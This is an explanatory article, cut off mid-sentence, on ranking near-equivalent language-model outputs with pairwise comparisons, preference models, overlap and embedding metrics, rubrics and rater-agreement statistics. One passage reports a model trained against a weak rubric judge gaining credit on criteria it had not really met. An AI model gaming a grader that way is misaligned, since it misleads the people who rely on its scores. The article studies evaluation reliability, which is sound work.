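# Ranking near-equivalent open-ended outputs with pairwise comparisons and learned preference models

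## What ranking near-equivalent outputs involves

Pairwise comparison is a way to rank things that can't be measured directly. Judges look at two items at a time and pick the better one, and a statistical model turns the picks into a score for each item. Psychologists developed the method in the 1920s to study attitudes and preferences. AI researchers now use it to rank the open-ended outputs of language models, which are programs that generate text. An output is open-ended when many different replies would satisfy the request, or prompt, as with summaries, stories and advice. The method works least well when two outputs are about equally good.

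*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) includes two machine-written summaries of a Reddit post by a young man who has his first ever date the next day. He met the girl at a festival a few days ago, they will cycle to the beach, and he wants to know what to bring and what to do there. In one summary, he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and what they should do. In the other, he is cycling to the beach on his first ever date, feels nervous and excited, and asks for tips. Both summaries are accurate, short and easy to read, but they share almost no details besides the beach and the request for advice.

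One of these summaries could be better in any of three senses. A reader who wants to help might give better advice after reading it, most people who saw both might pick it, or it might better satisfy a rule for good summaries that holds whatever anybody thinks. Stiennon and colleagues came close to writing such a rule for the people they hired. They listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, gave more weight to the qualities near the top, and warned that there were no hard and fast rules for trading one against another. The list doesn't settle which summary of the beach post is better, because it doesn't determine whether the essence is that this is a first date or that the two have already met.

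### Three cases that look alike in the data

Near-equivalent outputs are outputs for the same task whose difference in quality is small, absent or disputed, even if their wording is very different. These three situations are largely unrelated.

Sometimes the outputs are paraphrases with no meaningful difference between them. For example, a model asked twice for the same fact may state it in two different sentences. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) call such pairs indistinguishable in *Beyond the Binary*, and note that they occur both for prompts with one right answer and for prompts with many.

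Sometimes outputs differ in substance but are equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", for which "red" and "green" are different answers and both correct.

People sometimes disagree about which output is better. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, her future mother-in-law is coming along, and she fears that she will break down and offend her. One summary mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. It covers more of the post, but she never quite says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. The other mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of her troubles. Four labellers chose the broader summary and three chose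 the accurate one. They could have disagreed without anyone misreading anything, though raters also disagree for other reasons, such as haste.

Suppose each person has to choose. With a paraphrase, people have no basis for preferring either version, so they pick more or less at random. With "red" and "green", they pick a favourite colour or choose at random. On the wedding post, they pick with some conviction. All three cases can split the votes almost evenly, and someone who sees only the totals cannot tell which case produced them. A single vote per pair is even worse, because a near tie then looks the same as a clear win. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one vote per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

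It helps to let people declare a tie when they think neither output is better. Paraphrases should then get mostly ties, and disputed pairs should get few. But this helps only if the analyst keeps ties separate from preferences. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments on each pair of replies to open-ended prompts and analyzed similar-quality pairs and disputed pairs separately. Yet their measure of disagreement counts each tie as half a vote for the leading output, so a pair that all 25 people call a tie gets the same value as a pair that splits them evenly. Asking the same people again would in principle be more informative, because people should repeat a real preference but will often change a guess.

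Ties are also ambiguous. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) distinguish ties on pairs with the same content, ties on pairs that humans cannot reliably separate either, and ties where the judge has missed a real difference. In the last case, the outputs may not be near-equivalent, even though the recorded verdicts suggest they are.

### Equal meaning and equal quality

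Claiming that two outputs are equally good is different from claiming that they mean the same thing, because it concerns quality rather than content. A claim of equal quality is incomplete until someone specifies what the outputs are good for and in whose judgment.

Even the claim about content is inexact. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as stretches of language, from phrases to whole documents, that share a meaning but may differ in wording and structure. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" are paraphrases with no words in common, whereas deleting one "not" from a sentence reverses its meaning but barely changes its wording. *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022) describes a strict definition, under which two texts mean the same if a reader could infer each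 from the other. Many researchers require only approximately the same meaning, and according to *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) the field has no universally accepted definition. Whether two expressions are equivalent also depends on context. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" mean roughly the same thing, but someone who dislikes chihuahuas doesn't necessarily dislike dogs.

Researchers who study how varied a model's replies are use a looser standard, based on what the user would gain. *NoveltyBench* (2025) defines "functional equivalence" so that two outputs differ only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one. *MemBubble* (2026) applies this test relative to the user's question and treats differences in style, tone and length as trivial. Ignoring those differences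 makes sense when counting distinct ideas, but it would be a poor way to test for equal quality, since style and length are often what make one summary better than another.

Similar phrasing can also hide a difference in meaning. Another post that Stiennon and colleagues reproduce comes from a dog owner who has found only one flea treatment that works, Comfortis, and worries that it may harm the dogs. Two summaries of the post are worded almost alike. Both say that the fleas persist and that the owner wants something that lasts, and both ask whether anyone has experience. But one lists Comfortis among the products that fleas now resist, which the post contradicts. The other says that nothing has worked, which is also wrong, though it keeps the request for information about Comfortis. A rater who skims will see only a paraphrase, so ranking the summaries requires reading the post, noticing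 that they make different mistakes, and deciding which is worse.

Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, argued that nobody can evaluate a summary properly without knowing its purpose, and she dismissed the general-purpose summary as an illusion. She included the situation, the audience and the use in a summary's purpose. A summary may help someone find a document, preview it, remember it or do without it. Her worked example is a service that condenses book reviews for public librarians, who may have no easy access to the full review. A demanding test would be whether librarians buy the same books after reading the summary as they would after reading the review. A teaser meant to get people to read the review might fail that test even if it served its own purpose extremely well.

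Some later designs include the purpose in the question. In *Summarization with Graphical Elements* (2022), raters chose which summary was more useful for previewing a news article and which was more useful for replacing it, and the two choices could differ. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) has separate questions for retrieving a document, previewing it, substituting for it and refreshing one's memory of it.

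A ranking also depends on whose judgment counts. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that would convey the post faithfully to a reader who could not see it, "according to our judgments", and they hired labellers to make those judgments on their behalf. Padmakumar and colleagues targeted the share of users who prefer one output to the other. These targets can differ, since the researchers could all agree on a pair that divides users. The *preference probability* is the chance that a judge drawn from a stated population prefers output A to output B. Without a stated population, it has no definite meaning. A high preference probability does not prove quality, because most judges can prefer a pleasant summary that misleads them.

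Outputs with different meanings can be equally good, as "red" and "green" are. Outputs can also differ in quality when they mean the same thing, so checking that their meanings match does not show that they deserve the same score. Some of the definitions in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* treat paraphrasing as turning difficult sentences into simple ones, or poor ones into polished ones, and Wahle asks why one version of a text reads better than another that differs only slightly in diction or punctuation.

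Two different outputs that nobody can rank may not be equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains a test for this with Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the two careers were exactly equal in value, any slight improvement to the legal career would make it the better one, but Raz thought that it would not. The same seems true of the beach summaries. Cutting the needless "Thanks!" from the end of one improves it a little, but a reader who was torn before will probably still be torn.

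Ruth Chang concludes from such cases that the items are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others reply that "better" is vague, or that one item really is better and people lack the knowledge to see it. Wlodek Rabinowicz counts two things as on a par when a rational person may prefer either, which fits the wedding-dress summaries if neither group of labellers was making a mistake. A method that gives each output a single number cannot record parity, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

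### From outputs to a ranking

A *judge* is anything that evaluates outputs, and a *rater* is a human judge. A *preference model* is a neural network trained on comparisons to predict which output people prefer. Researchers call it a reward model when it gives each output a score for use in training. A *language-model judge* is a general language model prompted to compare or grade outputs. Both kinds of machine judge are appealing in large part because human raters are slow and expensive.

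Ranking starts with several outputs for each prompt. Stiennon and colleagues used outputs from successive versions of their model and the Reddit users' own summaries. A judge then makes a *pairwise comparison* between two outputs, sometimes with the option of declaring a tie or giving a strength of preference such as "slightly better". The alternative is an *absolute rating*, which scores one output on its own, for example from 1 to 5. Judges may show *position bias*, favouring an output because of where it appears, for instance first, so careful evaluators show each pair in both orders.

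The instructions matter a great deal at this step when the outputs are close. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), raters ranked six summaries at a time and could tie two only if they were exact copies or if no distinguishing feature made one superior. A small detail was enough to rank one higher. Two summaries that must be ranked differently under this rule might well belong to the same class under the rule in *MemBubble*.

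Next, a statistical model converts the verdicts into scores. The usual choice is the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the preference probability is the logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of the difference between two outputs' scores. This difference is called the *margin*, though researchers also use that word for a minimum difference they require when training a preference model. When the margin is near zero, the votes should split about evenly. Sorting the outputs by score gives the ranking. Researchers can score and rank whole systems in the same way by pooling comparisons over many prompts.

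A ranking of this sort is *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Real judges' preferences are not always transitive. With close outputs, a particular problem is that differences too small to notice can add up to a clear preference. For example, if each draft in a series is a few words longer than the one before, a reader may notice no difference between neighbouring drafts but still plainly prefer the shortest to the longest.

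The scores have three main uses. Researchers compare AI systems by how often judges prefer their outputs. In best-of-N selection, developers have a system write several drafts and return the one with the highest score. Developers also use the scores to train a model to produce more outputs like those that scored well.

### Why close outputs matter more as systems improve

When one summary is garbled or full of invented facts, nearly any judge will pick the other. As systems improve, such easy pairs become rarer, and judges more often have to choose between two competent outputs. Best-of-N selection tends to produce these closer pairs because all the drafts come from one system answering one prompt. Training does too, since developers can repeatedly collect new comparisons on outputs from the latest version of the model. On tasks that systems still fail at, outputs will continue to differ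 plainly.

When two outputs are similar in accuracy and coverage, length, polish or position on the screen can decide the comparison, and a judge with even a slight bias towards one of these may apply it to pair after pair. On a leaderboard, that might move a system up a few places. In training, the effect can accumulate because the developer keeps rewarding the model for a feature nobody asked for. This is partly why Malik and colleagues want a reward model's scores to differ more between right and wrong answers than between one right answer and another.

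Two answers can also differ greatly even when the vote between them is close. Stiennon and colleagues expected AI systems' mistakes to become subtler and more safety-critical as the systems grew more powerful and took on more important tasks. Two answers may then look equally good to every available judge even though one contains an important error.

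## Why scoring rules fail on differently worded answers

A scoring rule is a fixed procedure that turns an output into a number or a pass/fail verdict. Rules are much cheaper than raters and give the same result every time. Most of them compare the output with a *reference*, an answer that someone wrote or collected in advance. Such a rule can reject a good answer because its wording differs from the reference (a *false negative*) or accept a bad answer because its wording is close (a *false positive*).

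Suppose the reference is "The meeting was moved to Friday because the hall was flooded." One answer correctly paraphrases it as "Flooding in the hall pushed the meeting to Friday." Another copies the reference but changes Friday to Monday, so anyone who relies on it will turn up on the wrong day. A good rule would score the paraphrase well above the copy.

### Exact match and answer checkers

Exact match scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. Both answers about the meeting get 0. The rule hardly ever accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects almost every correct answer longer than a few words.

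Exact match does badly even on short answers. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, labelled 1,288 answers that eight language models gave to reading-comprehension questions, where the right answer is usually a name, a number or a date. Exact match had a correlation of only 0.22 with these human labels, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One of the stronger models never matched a reference exactly, often because it added a percent sign or a unit to a bare number.

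Developers who train models on mathematics use a more forgiving program called an answer checker or verifier. It extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference, so that "1/2" and "0.5" can both pass. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers. That share fell to 78% on a harder set of mathematics problems and below 60% on general science questions. It also fell when stronger models wrote the answers, apparently because questions that only strong models can solve tend to have harder-to-parse answers.

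Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two language models regrade 226,000 answers that one checker had rejected. Both models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. This figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. The most common causes of wrong rejections were ordinary words in an answer, formatting, and differences of notation, such as writing a range as an interval or as an inequality.

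*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) needed no grader because it rewrote correct answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical value. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. Two were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases. With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop to an accepted expression could get it rejected. Another checker allowed an error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The percentages don't estimate how often a checker fails in use, because real answers contain these variations at different rates from Xin's test set. They do show how hard it is to list all the ways of writing a number, and there are far more ways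 to write a sentence.

### Word overlap

Overlap metrics give partial credit for shared words. The simplest, unigram F1, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the fraction of the answer's words that also occur in the reference and *R* is the fraction of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. The paraphrase has nine words, the reference has eleven, and they share six: "the" twice, "hall", "meeting", "to" and "Friday". So *P* is 6/9, *R* is 6/11 and F1 is 0.60. The Monday answer shares ten of its eleven words with the reference, so its F1 is 0.91.

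BLEU, a metric from machine translation, also looks at word order. It counts how many of the answer's sequences of one, two, three and four words occur in the reference, and combines the four shares:

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ *wₙ* log *pₙ*)

Here *pₙ* is the share of the answer's *n*-word sequences that also appear in the reference, the weights *wₙ* are normally 1/4 each, and BP penalizes answers shorter than the reference. For the Monday answer the shares are 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 4/8, which gives a score of 0.70. The paraphrase has no three-word sequence in common with the reference, so it scores zero unless the software smooths zero counts. ROUGE, a family of metrics common in summarization, depends more on how much of the reference the answer covers.

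| Rule | Correct paraphrase | Wrong day |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Unigram F1 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| ROUGE (single words, recall) | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0 | 0.70 |

The overlap metrics rank the answers in the wrong order because they treat "Friday" as one word among eleven. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of similarity thresholds in AI agents, measured word overlap as the number of distinct words two statements share divided by the number that occur in either. The average was about 0.72 between a decision and its reversal, but only 0.06 between a decision and a faithful restatement.

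In open-ended tasks, a good answer can also differ in meaning from the reference. In the rainbow example, "green" would get no credit because the reference is "red".

Even so, word overlap can predict users' preferences surprisingly well on ordinary requests. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took about 900 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the replies of two models. They had other language models write reference replies, and predicted that users would prefer the reply with the higher BLEU score. With five references per prompt, this agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always picking the longer reply. Extra references help because BLEU credits a word sequence that occurs in any of them, so a paraphrase has more chances to match.

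One of Chang and colleagues' prompts asks for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reply with the right figure and the two language headings gets the higher BLEU score because the reference has them too. BLEU scores can therefore reflect facts and formatting when a good reference contains them. With references from a very weak model, agreement fell to 60.9%, which is worse than ranking replies by length. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look quite different. Chang and colleagues sampled their pairs at random, so many of the replies probably differed plainly in quality. Their result gives little reason to trust BLEU when both replies have the facts right.

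### Embedding similarity

An embedding model is a neural network that converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. This partly solves the paraphrase problem, since "pushed" and "moved" can count as similar.

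Similarity scores can stay high when a small change reverses or falsifies a statement. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports that simple paraphrases of factual statements consistently scored above 0.95 with one embedding model, but so did some pairs that differed by a negation, a date or quantity, or the relation between the same two names. Changing Friday to Monday is a similar edit. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants left a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the two sentences left 0.98.

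Embeddings respond to meaning, including negation, but they also respond to wording, and a natural reversal leaves most of the wording unchanged. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* first compared reversals and restatements as people would naturally write them, and the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did in all 180 cases. When the paper compared reversals and restatements with similar word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

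Cosine similarity scores also depend on topic, which all answers to an open-ended prompt share. Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind*, which argues that language models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts, treated a cosine above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Its baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, which is around 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the original answers with a stricter baseline, the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief.

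Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8 in similarity, and the typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72. The lower percentage comes from a language model that read the answers and labeled the idea in each. The higher one comes from clustering the embeddings themselves, which is partly circular, so the 20% deserves more weight. Similarity still carried some information, since the answers that Jiang and colleagues compared exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But a score above 0.8 does not show that two answers make the same point, let alone that they are equally good.

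### Why moving the cut-off doesn't help much

Using a similarity score to mark answers right or wrong requires a cut-off. A higher cut-off accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more correct paraphrases. A cut-off can avoid both errors only if every correct answer scores above every wrong one. In the meeting example, the wrong answer has a unigram F1 of 0.91 and the correct one 0.60. A cut-off of 0.60 or less accepts both, one between 0.60 and 0.91 accepts only the wrong answer, and a higher one rejects both.

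Pairs of answers that share an idea usually have more similar embeddings than pairs that don't, but the scores of the two groups overlap a lot. In the data that Schaeffer and colleagues labelled by idea, the pair with the shared idea had the higher cosine similarity about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The right cut-off also changes from prompt to prompt. The average similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.33 for one prompt to 0.81 for another, so a single cut-off will be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others.

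Ho and colleagues tried six cut-offs for unigram F1, from 0.3 to 0.8. The correlation with human labels ranged from 0.24 for the strictest to 0.45 for the most lenient. A language model given the question, the reference and the answer reached 0.85 on average, so the F1 score lacked information that no cut-off could recover.

Another remedy is to add tests for known errors. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* describes a system that kept a cut-off of 0.95 and added separate checks for negations, numbers and relations. This is sensible when the developer can predict the errors, but there are many to predict, including swapping who did what to whom or attaching an adjective to the wrong noun. Training the embedding model to notice such edits makes it generalize less well in dense retrieval, according to *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense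 Retrieval Generalization* (2026).

Someone who only wants a ranking can skip the cut-off and sort the outputs by score, which orders them by closeness to the reference. Continuous metrics rarely give two different texts the same score, so they will also rank one perfect paraphrase above another for no good reason.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the reference with a list of criteria, such as "gives the new day" and "explains the reason". A rater or a language model decides whether the answer meets each one, and the score is usually a weighted sum:

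*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*

where *xᵢ* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if not, and *wᵢ* is the criterion's weight. With these two criteria, the paraphrase gets full marks and the Monday answer loses the points for the day. So a rubric can solve the problem that defeats the overlap metrics, as long as someone has written the right criteria.

Language models now apply rubrics nearly as consistently as people do. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, a language-model judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels, and the annotators agreed with each other on 88.9%. The gap was wider in *BLUEX v2* (2026), which grades written answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. Two human graders had a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.82, while the model reached 0.64 with one grader and 0.69 with the other. The model's most common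 mistake was giving credit where the humans gave none.

That leniency seems to be common. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checking and found that rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while language models that judge answers or apply rubrics mostly err by accepting incorrect ones. On one mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, whereas a language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Both kinds of checker have exceptions. Software tests, for example, are rules that often accept incorrect programs.

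Rubrics have also proved useful in training. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which a checklist judge picked the better answer less reliably than specialized reward models did, but produced better models when used for training. On a set of health questions, models trained with rubrics written using a reference answer scored 35.9, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without one.

Even when raters largely agree on each criterion, the total score may not rank answers correctly. They may all agree that two summaries meet all six criteria and that one of them is better.

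### Listing what matters in advance

Whoever writes a rubric has to decide beforehand which features matter and how much, but in open-ended work both depend on the prompt. Suppose a meeting has been moved to Friday because of a flood. If someone asks when the meeting is, "Friday" is nearly the whole answer and the flood is an aside. If they ask why the plan changed, the answer needs to mention the flood, and leaving out the day does little harm. In the organiser's email to the guest speaker, an apology may matter more than the cause.

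How much one feature should count can also depend on another. In a weighted sum, a friendly tone earns the same points whether or not the day is right, so a warm, tidy message with the wrong day can outscore a curt one with the right day. The rule's author can fix this by letting a wrong day cancel all the other points. But 20 features form 190 pairs that might interact, and the important interactions differ between prompts.

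Scoring rules cause the most trouble when the outputs are close, because two competent answers will usually both meet the obvious criteria. The difference between them is then likely to be something the rule's author didn't list, or a trade-off that the weights get wrong.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, include a version of this problem in their formal model. They assume that true quality depends on the question and on a few relevant attributes of the answer, such as factuality. An answer also has many more irrelevant attributes, and nobody has a full list of them. The researchers therefore ask a language model to name the relevant attributes for each question, instead of using one list for all questions.

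Writing a new rubric for each prompt can make a model less accurate at judging answers. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a small language model choose the best of several answers on RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues. Its accuracy was 57.0% without a rubric and 50.6% when it first wrote one for each prompt. A stronger model gained less than half a percentage point from writing rubrics. Another model classified a sample of the small model's failures, attributing 34.2% to missing criteria and 24.1% to rigid or irrelevant criteria. Yue and colleagues blame these problems mainly on writing the rubric before seeing the answers, since the feature that separates two answers may become apparent only when both are visible.

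A better judge cannot make up for a poor rubric. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to score well on rubrics. With a weak judge, a growing share of the model's gains came from criteria it had not really met. A strong judge largely avoided this, but judges comparing the answers without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

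Yue and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy with a different kind of guidance. They gave a language model 100 cases from each domain, such as factual questions or safety, with the right choice marked in each, and had it write instructions for judging that domain. Unlike a plain list of criteria, these instructions can include steps for comparing answers head to head and rules that apply only under certain conditions. With them, the small model's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 70.5%. The method doesn't require anyone to list the relevant features in advance, but it does require the right choices for 100 cases per domain.

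## Comparing instead of rating, and how far people agree

Raters can judge close outputs without a list of features written in advance, either by rating each output or by comparing them. Comparison has become the usual choice because raters are thought to agree more when they compare, but the evidence for that is mixed. Raters often disagree about close outputs with either method.

### Why raters' scales get in the way

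Suppose a strict rater gives two summaries 2 and 3 out of 5, and a lenient rater gives the same two summaries 4 and 5. Both think the second is better. But if the lenient rater sees only the first summary and the strict rater sees only the second, the first gets a 4 and the second gets a 3, which is the wrong order.

A simple model of a rating is

*r* = *q* + *b* + *e*

where *q* is the output's quality, *b* is the rater's offset (how generous that person is) and *e* is random error. When one rater judges both A and B, the difference between the two ratings is (*q*_A − *q*_B) + (*e*_A − *e*_B). The offset has cancelled. Some raters also spread their scores more widely than others, but that multiplies the difference by a positive number and can't change which output comes out ahead.

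Offsets between annotators can be large. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of benchmarks for emotional text generation, three annotators rated the same outputs, and their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Pairwise comparisons would have removed these offsets, but not differences in taste. The differences between the eight systems they rated looked far too large to be chance when tested against ordinary noise, but were consistent with chance (*p* = 0.76) when tested against how much the annotators disagreed about which systems were better.

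### The same raters using both methods

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. Five specialists in each of three genres scored the 50 paintings in their genre from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs, with ties allowed.

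The experts used the rating scale very differently from one another, even though they could consult reference paintings for each score level throughout. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and correlated it with the group's ranking. The correlations ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings.

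Some of this lead could come from averaging out errors, because each expert judged each painting about 24 times when comparing and only once when rating. Zhao and colleagues report that the lead remained when they equalised the number of judgments. They also compared single verdicts by deriving a preference from each expert's two ratings for each of the same 612 pairs, so that offsets cancelled under both methods. Agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss' kappa, explained below) was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for preferences derived from ratings. The five-point scale probably explains part of the remaining gap, since an expert who scores 50 paintings has to give many of them the same number. Familiarity may also explain some of it, because the experts always did the comparisons second.

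The comparisons took about 108 expert-hours and the ratings about 7. A project with a fixed budget might do better to hire more people and have them rate. The ranking from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the full panel's. The ranking from three experts' ratings reached 0.910 with the full panel's ratings, in roughly a fifth of the time. The difference between these correlations somewhat overstates the advantage of rating, since three experts make up more of a five-person panel than one does.

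In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found almost no advantage in comparing texts over rating them. Thirty-three annotators from a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of chatbot replies both ways, with two annotators per pair. The two gave the same verdict (A, B or no preference) on 59% of pairs when they compared the replies (kappa 0.40) and on 54% when the researchers derived the verdict from ratings (kappa 0.38). The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so much of the disagreement may have been about what matters in a reply, which neither method can remove.

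An annotator's comparisons matched the preferences implied by their own ratings on only 60% of pairs, about as often as two different annotators agreed. Only about 25% of the cases that caused strong disagreement were the same under both methods. A pair that looks disputed under one method may therefore look clear under the other, so a project can't determine which pairs are close by using only one method.

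Comparison helps most when different raters would otherwise score different outputs, because nothing else then cancels the raters' offsets. If each rater sees both outputs anyway, these two studies suggest that comparison brings at most a modest gain.

### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose two messages about the flooded hall both give the wrong day, and raters prefer the friendlier one. The record looks the same as it would if both messages were correct, so someone who reads only the comparisons can't tell that both are wrong.

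Scores fitted to comparisons have the same limitation, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves those differences unchanged, so the scale has no fixed zero and no score on it means "acceptable". If all eight drafts are bad, best-of-N selection will still return the best one without any warning.

Comparisons also can't be used to rank two outputs against each other unless they have been compared directly or through a chain of other comparisons. Zhao and colleagues' experts never compared a landscape with a flower painting, so their comparisons couldn't show which was better. The researchers solved this by anchoring the scale to a few paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, while the comparisons determined most of the order. Scores from two fitting methods then differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale,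 compared with 0.282 without the anchors.

### Four ways to ask

The simplest question is a forced choice, in which raters must pick output A or output B even when unsure. Every vote therefore favors one output, but a guess is recorded the same way as a firm preference, and a shared liking for longer or tidier outputs can bias the guesses.

When raters can declare ties, each has to decide how small a difference to ignore, and they decide this differently. In the painting study, tie rates ranged from 0 to 25.7%, and experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus. A tie option therefore brings back a version of the scale problem that comparison was meant to solve.

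Some researchers split the tie into "both good" and "both bad". Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, where over 1,900 native speakers made more than 120,000 comparisons of synthetic speech in ten Indian languages. The split distinguishes a tie between two good recordings from a tie between two poor ones, but a vote for A still doesn't show whether A was good or just less bad than B. Raters also need a standard for "good" to choose between the two kinds of tie, and Anand and colleagues chose comparisons partly because absolute ratings depend on each rater's standards.

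In a graded comparison, people say how much better the preferred output is. In *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), seven people compared pairs of AI-generated videos and called the preferred one "much", "clearly" or "slightly" better, with no option for a tie. One person chose "much better" for 5.2% of pairs and another for 62.6%. This difference doesn't affect the paper's ranking of the video systems, which uses only which video each person preferred. The paper also reports a separate score that weights the three answers 3, 2 and 1. In that score, the second person's average vote counts about 40% more than the first's, perhaps only because that person uses stronger words.

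### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters judge ten pairs. They both pick A on five pairs and both pick B on two. Only the first rater picks A on two other pairs, and only the second picks A on the last pair.

*Percentage agreement* is the share of pairs on which they give the same verdict, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. It is easy to understand, but two people who chose by flipping coins would also agree about half the time.

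*Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater picked each option at the same overall rate but independently of the other rater. The first rater picks A 70% of the time and the second 60%, so *p*ₑ is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, and kappa is 0.16/0.46, or 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for three or more raters.

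*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, here 0.3. *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected between two votes drawn at random from all 20 votes. The raters cast 13 votes for A and 7 for B, so *D*ₑ is 2 × 13 × 7 / (20 × 19), or 0.479, and alpha is 0.37. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing votes. On a rating scale, it can also count a 1 and a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 and a 5.

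If raters choose each of two options about equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is twice the percentage agreement minus one. A tie option lowers chance agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators chose A 43% of the time, B 37% and neither 20%, so two people answering at random in those proportions would agree on about 36% of pairs. Their 59% agreement is therefore further above chance than 59% would be on a forced choice. They also report a "soft" agreement of 81%, which also counts a match whenever either person had no preference. That figure is hard to interpret, because an annotator who answered "no preference" every time would reach 100%.

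*Two Emojis of Difference* reports correlations of about 0.17 between annotators' ratings, but an alpha of only 0.014. Unlike correlation, alpha penalises offsets, such as one annotator rating everything higher than another. Correlation is therefore more relevant for ranking outputs, though 0.17 is also very low.

### How well a perfect judge could do

Agreement between raters limits how well any judge can score, but it isn't itself the limit. Suppose a share *p* of people prefer A and the rest prefer B, with no ties. Two people drawn at random agree if both prefer A or both prefer B:

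P(agree) = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

With *p* = 0.6, this is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. On the same pair, a judge that always picks the output the majority prefers would match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time and be marked wrong the other 40%. No judge can do better without knowing something about the individual rater.

Researchers often test judges against the majority vote of several raters, which raises the limit:

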